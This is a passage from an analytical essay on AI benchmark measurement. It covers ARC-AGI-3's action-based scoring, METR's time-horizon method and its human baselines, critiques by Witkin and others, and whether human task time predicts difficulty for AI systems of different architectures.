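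### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has a handful of buttons, or can click on a cell, and gets no explanation of the rules or even of the goal. The designers wanted the hidden games to differ from the 25 public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less. For each level, they compare the number of actions a system takes with the number people needed:

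level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions and a system needs 20, the system scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight because they require the player to combine skills learned in earlier ones. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A system that completes only the first four levels can get at most 10/15, or 67%. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

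A system that beats the human baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, but no more than 100% on a game. The bonus can make up for a weak level in the same game, so a system can reach 100% without matching people on every level. The paper's formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132% on a level, but its text gives the limit as 115%.

The formula treats actions in the game as the resource a learner should use sparingly. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, the amount of thinking does not affect the score. A system that worked through a billion possible futures before each move would score the same as one that found the answer immediately, provided they made the same moves. The foundation considered counting time, computing power, data and risk as well, but decided to use the number of actions as a proxy for all of them.

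To set the human reference, the foundation tested members of the public in San Francisco, with about ten people attempting each game once. The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* makes clear that this means at least two people completed each game. All ten players finished one of the public games, but only 2 of 14 finished another. Its table for the 25 public games adds up to 145 completions in 342 attempts, or 42%. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. A typical member of the public would therefore score well below 100%. The foundation originally set the baseline by the second-best player, but found that luck on a single level could then dominate a score.

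The best language models scored 0.5% or less when the benchmark appeared. By November 2026, the leading models scored close to the maximum in at least one of the two test setups. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other setup uses a provider adapter, software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

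| Model | Release in 2026 | Standard setup | Best score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports of GPT-6 Astra's success compare its 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores come from different setups. In the same setup as Sol, Astra scored 62.7%, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI had already tripled GPT-5.6's score by letting the model keep its reasoning and compress its history, as described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). People remember their earlier thinking as they play the games, so a setup that keeps the model's reasoning is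 arguably closer to the conditions of the human test. However, the standard setup is the same for every company's model, which makes their scores easier to compare.

The designers had expected machines to need far more actions than people, even in games the machines solved. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. Programs that try large numbers of moves still need many more actions.

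ARC-AGI-3 can score systems that aren't language models. Before the full release, the foundation held a trial competition on three hidden games. The winner, which scored 12.58%, was a convolutional network, a type of network designed for images, that learned to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up, which mapped the states of each game as a graph, scored 6.71%. But architectures are hard to compare by score alone, because systems with different abilities can get the same score. A system could score 25% by completing every game with twice as many actions as people, or by playing a quarter of the games as efficiently as people and making no progress in the rest.

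### Above the human level

The measures differ most in what they can register once a system has overtaken the people in the reference group.

| Measure | Reading at human level | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Human-normalised score | 100% | The highest score the game allows |
| Elo rating | The rating of the chosen human player | None in the formula |
| GDPval win-or-tie rate | Above 50%, depending on the share of ties | 100% |
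| ARC-AGI-3 score | 100% | 100% |

A human-normalised score can keep rising for a long time in a game with unlimited points, but in Pong, which ends when one side reaches 21, it stops at a perfect game. Elo ratings can rise as long as there is an opponent strong enough to win sometimes. Once only machines are that strong, we learn almost nothing new about people from the results.

Win rates stop distinguishing between models sooner. If a model already wins 95% of its comparisons with professionals, a large improvement in its work might raise the rate by only a point or two. Graders could instead compare models' work directly, as testers do with chess engines. But the resulting ranking would leave out professionals, and graders would have to judge work that might be better than their own.

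ARC-AGI-3 caps its scores, so they barely distinguish systems that match human performance from those that exceed it. A system that equals the human baseline on every level and one that needs half as many actions both score 100%. The action counts behind the score still show the difference, until a system reaches the fewest moves that can solve a level. The foundation is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal reports will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

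## Whose time is measured

On Atari games, the choice of human tester could decide whether a program counted as superhuman. Human time also depends on who is measured. Suppose a company's software prints the wrong date on some invoices, and three people separately try to fix it. The programmer who maintains the code has seen a similar fault before and finishes in 5 minutes. An equally skilled contractor who has never seen the code needs 80 minutes, mostly to find the right file. A novice has to learn the programming language first and takes three weeks. The fault is the same in all three cases, so human time is a property of the task and the person together, rather than of the task alone.

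The first premise of the argument for independence is that human time is a property of the task. This is not literally true, because the time also depends on whom evaluators time and under what conditions. Once they have settled both, though, the result stays the same whichever AI system later attempts the task. That would be enough for comparing architectures, as long as evaluators keep timing the same kind of people and AI does not affect the times in some other way. METR's practice doesn't fully meet either condition.

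### How METR timed people

Most of METR's times for tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST. According to Nathan Witkin's critical essay in Transformer, *Against the METR graph* (2026), the HCAST researchers recruited engineers mainly through the professional networks of METR employees. The recruits typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The researchers paid 140 recruits $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses, and these recruits made 563 attempts, about four each. Kwa and colleagues report that METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Of about 460 attempts on the HCAST tasks used for its first time horizons, METR kept 286 successful ones.

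METR set the human times in its other two collections differently.

| Collection | People | How METR set the human time |
|---|---|---|
| SWAA (1 to 30 seconds) | METR's own staff | Time taken to read a question and answer it |
| HCAST (1 minute to 30 hours) | Outside professionals | Geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an estimate |
| RE-Bench (8 hours) | Outside professionals, who could use AI tools | 8 hours for every task |

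For RE-Bench, METR gave people 8 hours and told them to score as highly as they could. It then used the average score of those who worked for 7 to 9 hours as the pass mark for AI systems. METR therefore fixed the time and measured the performance, the reverse of what it did for HCAST.

The reference group changes along the scale. GPT-2's 2-second horizon is based on the times of METR employees answering single questions, while recent models' horizons are based on the times of outsiders doing whole tasks. SWAA times also exclude reading the general instructions, while HCAST times include it. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that people often spent 25% to 75% of a 5-to-15-minute task reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The difference in timing may partly explain why models' success rates change abruptly between SWAA and HCAST, though the tasks differ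 too.

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task in its enlarged suite of 228 tasks. METR had no valid measured time for 29% of the tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. In the original suite, it had relied on estimates for only 21 tasks, or about 12%.

METR prefers the geometric mean partly because it predicts models' success better than the ordinary mean does, which gives language models a small influence over the human scale. METR also has a statistical reason unrelated to AI, which is that people's times on a task are spread roughly evenly around the middle only on a logarithmic scale.

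### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues also directly compared contractors with the people who maintain METR's internal code. The maintainers had dealt with five issues, or requests for repairs and improvements, as part of their normal work. METR then gave the same issues to the kind of contractors it uses for timing, and they took 5 to 18 times as long.

One issue, an error message about a missing file, took the maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another, about the weighting of results in a statistical procedure, took the maintainer 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes on it, and the solution still needed changes before METR could use it.

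METR gave the same issues to three language models. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on the missing file, but all three models scored zero on the weighting problem. Overall, the models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times. Kwa and colleagues infer that time horizons may correspond better to the work of people without background knowledge of the project. Five issues are a small sample, but the inference is plausible because a language model also starts each of METR's tasks without that knowledge.

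A different kind of AI system might build up knowledge of a project over months, as a maintainer does. The time contractors take to solve the project's problems could then be a poor guide to which ones are hard for that system. Contractors may not be the right reference group for every architecture, even though they suit language models.

### Witkin's objections

Witkin argues in Transformer that METR's times are too flawed to support any conclusion about what people can do. He objects first to the sample. METR has about three successful attempts per HCAST task, all by people from one social network, yet its publicity refers to how long tasks take "humans". METR's paper already describes the group more narrowly, as skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience. A time horizon based on their times is still meaningful as long as readers know who was timed.

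Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slowness. METR offered bonuses to prevent this. Anyone who succeeded received a bonus of half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person received the full rate multiplied by the same average. Witkin replies that most people could not expect to be the fastest, so they still earned more by taking longer.

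His reply holds for a person's total pay but not for their pay per hour. Suppose someone earns $100 an hour and succeeds at a task on which people spend an average of four hours. The bonus for success is $200. Finishing in four hours earns them $600, or $150 an hour, while stretching the work to five hours earns them $700, or $140 an hour. Working slowly is therefore more profitable only if they have no other work to move on to. Kwa and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early so that they could start on a more profitable task.

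Witkin's strongest point is that METR's times, and the models' horizons with them, are inflated because the people timed lacked specialist expertise. He bases this on the gap between contractors and maintainers and on the 50 recordings, in which people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another. If a task takes a contractor five hours and a specialist one hour, he argues, the five-hour figure exaggerates how well a model could replace the specialist.

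METR's paper supports much of this, since it compares models with people who lack context. But the factor of 5 to 18 comes from code that the maintainers knew very well, whereas METR designed its ordinary tasks to need little background. Specialists would probably have a smaller advantage on those tasks, but the five issues don't show how much smaller.

Finally, Witkin points out that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. This is true of the intervals on the chart, but METR did test the effect of errors in the times when it forecast when AI would be able to do month-long tasks. It multiplied each human time by a random factor drawn from the actual spread of people's attempts. This test accounts for chance differences between people, but not for a bias that affects all the recruits.

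### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

In November 2026, ErnestScribbler went further and calculated how uncertainty in the human times affects the horizons. The calculation accounted for failed attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that nobody completed, for which METR had to estimate a time. The horizons' confidence intervals widened by only 14%, and the doubling time barely changed in any version. Errors that vary randomly from task to task largely cancel out over a whole suite.

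An error shared by every task does not average out. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes could then be anywhere from 139 to 736 minutes, a range about as wide as METR's confidence interval for that model.

If METR's recruits took twice as long on every task as the people we care about, every measured horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the trend would be the same. For example, if three successive models have measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, the corrected figures are 30 minutes, 1 hour and 2 hours, and each is still double the one before. On METR's logarithmic chart, the correction moves the whole line down by one doubling without changing its slope.

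Halving every horizon delays the date at which models reach a given horizon by one doubling time. At one doubling every seven months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date by about eight months and a factor of 18 by about 29 months. This is why Kwa and colleagues could say that their forecast of AI agents doing days or weeks of software work within a decade would hold even with a tenfold error.

The error distorts the trend if it depends on task length. METR might, for example, give its harder tasks to stronger engineers. It would record the correct time for a one-hour task done by an ordinary recruit, but only 8 hours for a task that would take that recruit 16, because someone twice as fast did it. If AI takes 28 months to advance from the first task to the second, its horizon has doubled four times, once every seven months. METR would measure only three doublings, one about every nine months,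 and would underestimate the speed of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data to do so.

Two other features of METR's method probably also narrow the range of measured task lengths, which makes progress look slower than it is. Reading the instructions takes up much of the time recorded for short tasks, so they look longer than the work itself. METR also discards failed attempts, which makes long tasks look shorter because people fail those most often.

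Witkin expects a bias in the opposite direction. He suggests that specialists would save little time on very short tasks but a lot on long ones. Using specialists' times would then narrow the gap between long and short tasks and increase the doubling time. If he is right, METR has overestimated the speed of progress.

The little evidence available points against him, at least where the advantage comes from knowing the code. The maintainer was 16 times as fast as the contractor on the METR issue that took the maintainer 5 minutes, but less than 6 times as fast on the one that took 20. The second issue was two doublings longer than the first for maintainers, but only half a doubling longer for contractors. These are only two issues, and METR would normally have discarded the contractor's imperfect solution to the second.

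SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repairs to public software, gives a broader comparison. Its human times are annotators' estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. Using those times, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators underestimated contractors' times most on the easiest tasks. This widens the measured gap between easy and hard tasks and may explain part of the difference in doubling times, although the tasks also differ. The change in reference group may have considerably altered the measured speed of progress.

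### What to do with people who fail

METR discards failed human attempts because it would need far more attempts to work out how each task's success rate rises with the time people spend on it, and because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to a machine. But some failures show that a task is hard. If three people finish in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, two hours is too low an estimate for the group. Taking failures into account raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis.

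Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for people, using the same method as for AI. It was about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people to spend up to 8 hours on a task. METR considers the result artificially low because the payment scheme made it attractive to give up.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* counts people's failures as real failures and measures the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. If only 30% of people complete a task, a model that succeeds 35% of the time qualifies, although it would fall well short of METR's 50% threshold. By this measure, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period.

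The growth is faster because people succeed less often as tasks get longer. This lowers the success rate a model has to match, so a given improvement moves it further along the scale than it would against a fixed 50%. Both calculations use the same models, tasks and people. If METR is right that the payments caused many of the human failures, part of the difference between 1.9 and 6.8 months comes from how METR paid people.

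### When the people use AI

The people in the reference group may also have help from AI. METR allowed it for RE-Bench, which probably raised the pass mark, since the time was fixed at 8 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the time-horizon method to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and specifies a median AI researcher working without AI. It used a language model to estimate how long the work would take such a researcher, rather than timing one.

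As professionals come to rely on AI, evaluators will have to decide whether human time includes that help. If people using AI do a task in four hours instead of eight, its human time halves, and the horizon of an unchanged model falls too. Language models also save people the most time on work the models do well, so assisted times would reflect the strengths of the current paradigm. A later architecture with different strengths might then get an unusually long or short horizon only because of the tools people were using when METR timed them. If a language model estimates the human times, its blind spots could distort them in a similar way.

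Evaluators could avoid this by always timing people without AI. The scale would then stay fixed, but it would gradually stop reflecting how long the work takes in practice.

### Standards for human baselines

*STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses some of these concerns by asking developers who compare an AI system with people to say who the people were, how the evaluators recruited them and elicited their performance, how well the people did, and how their test differed from the AI system's. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical.

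The standard cites a 2025 paper by K. Wei and colleagues for a common fault that these questions would expose. Some reports say that a model scored above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were. They could have been members of the public or professional virologists.

STREAM covers how a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could time three friends and still satisfy it by describing them honestly. Its summary checklist also has no question about which people attempted which tasks, which someone would need to know to tell whether stronger recruits had altered METR's trend. For time horizons, a useful addition would be to publish every attempt, including the failures, with an anonymous label for each person.

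### Comparing a new architecture with an old one

Suppose a language model and a new kind of system attempted the same tasks, and the language model has a horizon of 10 hours and the new system 20. If specialists would have done every task in a fifth of the time, the horizons fall to 2 and 4 hours, but the new system's is still twice as long.

The errors cancel exactly only if they are equally large on every kind of task. If contractors were five times too slow at repairing unfamiliar code but not at mathematics, a system that was especially good at repairs would get an inflated horizon. This is a minor problem among the language models METR first tested, which tended to succeed on the same tasks, but a new architecture may succeed on different ones.

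Differences in human speed don't cancel out if evaluators time different people for each system. If METR retired its old tasks and timed new ones with specialists five times as fast as its contractors, a new system with a horizon of 4 hours would look much weaker than an old language model with a horizon of 20 hours, although the two might be equally capable. Running the old model on the new tasks would reveal the mistake, so evaluators need to keep some old systems in working order. The same check would help if they replaced measured times with estimates, as METR has largely done for its longest tasks.

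Under a safety rule with a fixed threshold, evaluators have no second system to check the result against. If the gap METR found on its five issues held for longer work, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take a maintainer between 2 and 8 hours. A rule that takes effect at 40 hours therefore has to specify whose hours it means, and evaluators have to keep timing the same kind of people after the architecture changes.

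## Does human time predict what machines find hard?

Even if evaluators always time the same kind of people, human time can measure machines only if machines fail more often at tasks that take people longer. METR found this pattern on its software tasks. In its March 2025 results, the correlation between the logarithm of a task's human time and the models' average failure rate was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none.

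These were all language models, so the figure doesn't show that a different kind of machine would find the same tasks hard. We would have more reason to expect that if we knew why longer tasks are harder.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple reason in 2025. Suppose that every minute of human work in a task gives an AI agent the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the attempt. A longer task contains more of these minutes, so the agent is less likely to get through them all. Its success rate then falls by half with every additional stretch of a certain length, much as a radioactive substance decays with a fixed half-life. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, notes that Ord found this model a good explanation of METR's original data. The formula is:

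probability of success = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

Here t is the time the task takes a human and h is the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of 120 minutes completes half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 120 × log2(1 ÷ 0.8), or about 39 minutes, and its 99% horizon is 120 × log2(1 ÷ 0.99), or under 2 minutes.

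METR's logistic curve is fairly close to Ord's model for short tasks but falls more slowly for long ones. The table compares the two, using the same 50% horizon for both and a logistic slope b of 0.7, as in the earlier worked example.

| Human time of the task | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 80% |
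| 1 hour | 71% | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 11% |

If Ord's model were right for every kind of AI, it would be a strong argument for the time scale. A new architecture could have a longer or shorter half-life than a language model, but longer tasks would be harder for both, and each system's half-life would determine the rest of its success curve. GPT-5 doesn't fit Ord's model very well. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, it should have had an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25.

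The model's other assumption is that mistakes are fatal, but whether they are depends on the system as well as the task. METR examined 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI system. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 failed that way twice. A system that notices and repairs nearly all its mistakes might not have a constant failure rate per minute, even if it makes mistakes as often as other systems.

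### What the success curve leaves open

Other analysts later fitted more flexible curves, which suggested that an agent's failure rate falls as it gets further into a task. By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that this decline means agents probably don't have a half-life.

Zhao shows that a success curve can't support this conclusion. The points on the curve come from different tasks, so the curve combines any change in the failure rate during a task with differences between tasks. Suppose that the failure rate within each task is constant, and that at every length half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 8 hours. The agent completes 58% of one-hour tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. The first hour reduces its success rate by 42 points, but lengthening a task from four hours to eight reduces it by only 11. Nearly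 all its successes on long tasks come from the easier half, which makes the agent seem to become more reliable as it goes on. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original work.

According to Zhao, when a curve has the shape METR uses and its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the failure rate within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 18% of its 50% horizon, so its curve is compatible with all three.

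Repeated attempts at the same task provide more evidence about whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, an agent is as likely to complete a 30-minute task in four out of four attempts as it is to complete a two-hour task with the same failure rate in one attempt. The horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which the four-out-of-four horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, this means the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of what Ord had concluded.

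This inference also assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that takes an hour altogether. That assumption can't be tested with METR's data. Zhao tested a version of it on two open reasoning models, using an artificial task whose steps a program could check one by one. In all four experiments, the models did worse on the same early steps when Zhao asked for twice as many steps in total. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to work with.

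An artificial exercise shows that a task can be harder from the start because it is long, though it may not be a good guide to software work. The extra difficulty probably depends on how a system stores and finds information, which a new architecture could easily change. If long tasks were harder only because they gave a system more chances to make a fatal mistake, we could expect them to be harder for almost any fallible machine. METR's data show that longer tasks are harder for language models, but not how much of the difficulty comes from those extra chances.

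### From human time to machine difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian leave the causes aside and estimate how closely difficulty follows human time. They use METR's results for 26 language models on 228 tasks, and analyse them with item response theory, a set of methods familiar from school testing. An examiner who doesn't know which questions are hard can work it out from the answers. A question that only the strongest pupils get right is probably hard, and a pupil who gets the hard questions right is probably strong. The statistical model estimates both at once, so that every task gets a difficulty and every AI an ability:

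log-odds of success = ability − slope × difficulty

The slope is the same for all 26 models. The difficulty of a task is then the sum of two parts:

difficulty = f(human time) + the task's own deviation

The function f is the conversion curve, and the deviation allows for tasks that are easier or harder than usual for the time they take humans. Related tasks can share part of their deviation.

METR's formula implies that f is a straight line when human time is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian required only that f be smooth and never decrease. Their best-fitting curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so knowing that a task takes a person 25 minutes rather than 3 barely helps predict whether a language model will complete it. This could be partly because METR's contractors often spent much of a short task reading the instructions, so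 differences in their times had little to do with the work itself.

To check that the curve wasn't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. The curve predicted results better than a straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement was for older AI models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the curve and the straight line gave almost the same predictions.

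Human time still predicts difficulty well on these tasks across the range from seconds to 30 hours. After rescaling, the abilities that Nguyen and Fithian estimated match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than their own corrected horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of the models' ability on these tasks, even where its minutes are wrong.

Time is only one outside quantity that evaluators could use to make a difficulty scale easier to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for any scale of this kind:

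1. Are the tasks representative of the real tasks that the scale is supposed to be about?
2. Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's ability account for the results, or would a more complicated model fit much better?
3. Does the outside quantity have an objective meaning that is the same for every task, is it the meaning we want, and have the evaluators measured it well?
4. Does the quantity predict how hard the tasks are for AI?
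5. Is its relationship with difficulty the same all along the scale, so that equal differences can be read equally?

They assume a favourable answer to the first three questions and test only the last two. On METR's tasks, the answer to the fourth question is favourable for human time overall but poor between 2 and 30 minutes, where the curve is flat. That flatness is also a problem for the fifth question. Nguyen and Fithian see no particular reason to expect the curve to stay nearly straight for tasks longer than METR's current ones.

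The third question concerns only tasks and people, so evaluators wouldn't need to answer it again for a new architecture. The second, fourth and fifth depend on which systems attempt the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's answers are based entirely on language models.

### Other kinds of work

METR has found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but the horizons themselves differ widely between domains. It expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a 2025 study by METR's Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng, shows the problem this creates. Human time might still rank tasks within a domain by how hard they are for AI, but it can't rank tasks from different domains together.

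The worse one concerns questions about videos, where human time had little relation to the models' success even within the domain. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR itself concluded that the time horizon was not a sound measure there. This is not very surprising, because people spend most of their time watching the video, which a machine may process in seconds. A question about a one-hour film may be no harder than one about a one-minute clip.

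The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* points out a similar mismatch in reading, where AI systems can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read. It also gives an example of the reverse, tasks that are quick for people but hard for AI systems. When the best systems could do METR programming tasks that take people roughly an hour, they scored only a little over 40% on OSWorld's desktop tasks. People scored far higher on those tasks and took a median of about 112 seconds.

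Kwa and Cheng also covered Tesla's self-driving software, whose rate was 0.6 doublings a year, or one every 20 months. Driving is probably the most natural domain for Ord's model. If a system needs a person to take over at a constant rate, averaging once every two hours of driving, its half-life is 0.69 × 2 hours, or about 83 minutes. A drive twice as long contains twice as many chances to fail, whatever the software's architecture. But this is because a long drive is largely a series of short drives, so a horizon for driving measures something rather different from a horizon for debugging.

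The largest test outside software is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech. The researchers took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, choosing ones in which a language model could plausibly save time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of about 150 words each, and 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025 produced answers. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation estimated how long the task would take and rated five models' answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that the answers came from AI. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without changes.

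In the 60,845 ratings, success was only weakly related to human time. The models met the standard in 60% of cases overall, and a tenfold increase in task length lowered this by 6.6 points. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it was four times as steep. If models succeeded on 60% of tasks of a given length, their success rate on tasks ten times longer would be 53% for the workplace tasks and 34% for METR's.

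A time horizon isn't much use when the curve is this flat. By the formula Mertens and colleagues fitted, the models as a group succeed on 69% of 6-minute tasks, 63% of one-hour tasks and 57% of 10-hour tasks. Their 50% horizon would be about 100 hours and their 80% horizon less than 3 seconds. Small changes in the success rate also move the horizon a long way. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of task leading models can do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but they prefer to measure progress by the success rate, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

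The effect of task length also varied between kinds of work. Mertens and colleagues found that the models did significantly worse on longer tasks in 11 of the 22 job families, but found no clear effect in the other 11, which included legal work and most healthcare jobs. Computer and mathematical jobs had nearly the same slope as the whole collection, so the difference between software and other work can't fully explain the contrast with METR. The way the researchers set and judged the tasks must matter too.

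One difference is that METR's agents have to produce something that works, often through a long series of actions, while Mertens and colleagues' models wrote a single answer of no more than 700 words. The task description also gave the models all the information they needed. If a report takes an employee two days because the figures are in five offices, a model given the figures in the question avoids most of the difficulty. A rater can also accept an answer that would have failed in use.

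Inaccurate estimates of human time would also make the curve look flatter if the errors varied from task to task. Doubling every estimate would leave the slope unchanged. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR, which they consider implausible, but smaller errors may still explain some of the difference.

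Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope might depend on whether longer tasks have longer chains of steps that must all go right. If the chains are much longer, success falls steeply with human time. If the tasks take longer for some other reason, such as the amount of text a person has to type, success falls slowly or not at all. By this account, human time predicts difficulty only where it is a good proxy for the number of dependent steps, and that number is close to what METR hoped to capture by timing experts.

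Some tasks are hard for present models for reasons that have little to do with how long they take. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that require judgment to METR's tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, but METR's staff didn't consider any of these evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument need not take long, yet the best models of the time could complete software tasks that take a person a week.

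This probably has to do with how models are trained. Developers have made models much better at programming and mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training process rewards the successful ones. This works best when a program can check the answer, and it is hard to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether an idea was good. Which tasks are hard for present models therefore depends partly on which answers can be checked automatically. An AI system that learned differently might not have the same gap between programming and judgment.

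### When models fail on the same tasks

Even among METR's software tasks, those with the same human time vary widely in difficulty. The March 2025 paper shows that different models tend to agree about which ones are hard. The average correlation between two models' success rates across the tasks was 0.73. Much of this agreement simply reflects the fact that all the models do better on short tasks, so METR also calculated how far each result departed from what the task's length would predict:

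excess success = (actual success rate − predicted success rate) ÷ predicted success rate

If a model is expected to complete a task 50% of the time but completes it 75% of the time, its excess success is 0.5. If it never completes the task, its excess success is −1. The average correlation between models on this measure was 0.40, so when one model did unexpectedly badly on a task, the others tended to do so too, with many exceptions.

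METR found part of the reason when it checked the longer tasks for 16 features of untidy real-world work, such as novel situations, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time. Each additional feature lowered success by about 8 points compared with what the task's length predicted. These features accounted for only about a quarter of the variation.

Errors in the human times could produce some of the remaining agreement. If METR recorded one hour for a task that would normally take people four, every model would do worse on it than expected. Such errors would not favour one architecture over another. Some tasks may also be harder for any machine than other tasks with the same human time, perhaps because one small oversight ruins the result. A new architecture would then have trouble with the same tasks as a language model, and the scale would still work.

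The models may instead fail on the same tasks because they are similar. They are trained on much the same text and in similar ways, and they all act by writing commands. If these similarities explain the shared failures, the conversion curve describes how hard the tasks are for language models, and another architecture could have a different curve. That curve might be steep between 2 and 30 minutes, where the language models' curve is flat, or flat everywhere.

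Nguyen and Fithian's results fit this possibility but don't prove it. A single curve shared by all 26 models predicted results better than a straight line, whereas METR had earlier tried a separate curve for each model and found no improvement. The language models therefore seem to share roughly the same curve. That curve could come from the tasks or from the paradigm, and testing more language models wouldn't help to distinguish the two explanations.

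The relationship between human time and success varies slightly even among language models. In Mertens and colleagues' survey, success fell more steeply with task length for models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than for smaller ones, while models released in 2025 had almost the same slope as those from 2023 and 2024. A change of architecture could affect the slope much more than size did.

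Because language models tend to fail at the same tasks, METR's trend also looks more secure than a comparison between architectures would be. If METR chooses tasks that are easy for their length, the horizons of all language models rise together and the trend hardly changes. This is why METR is more confident in the trend than in any single horizon. But those tasks might not be easy for a system of another kind, so its horizon might not rise with the others. The comparison would then include the full error, which could be large. The upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval was more than four times the lower limit.

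Evaluators could test for this problem once they have a capable system that isn't a language model, by running it on METR's existing tasks, fitting its success curve, and calculating its excess success on each task. If its excess success correlated with the language models' at about 0.40, then probably either the tasks are hard for reasons that both kinds of system share, or METR's human times are wrong on the same tasks for both. If the correlation were near zero, the difficulties that language models share would be mostly specific to them. Human time might still predict the new system's failures well, but evaluators would have to estimate its conversion curve separately before comparing its horizon with a language model's. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that, for robots, some quantity other than human time may predict difficulty better.

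## Do equal steps on the scale mean equal gains?

A scale can rank tasks correctly by difficulty without correctly measuring how much harder one is than another. METR counts progress in doublings, and the third premise of the argument for independence is that every doubling of human time is an equal gain, whether it takes a system from one minute to two or from one week to two. People who read the chart in minutes often assume instead that a system with a four-hour horizon is twice as capable as one with a two-hour horizon. These assumptions conflict because going from 2 hours to 4 and from 4 to 8 are each one doubling, but the second step adds twice as many minutes.

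### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

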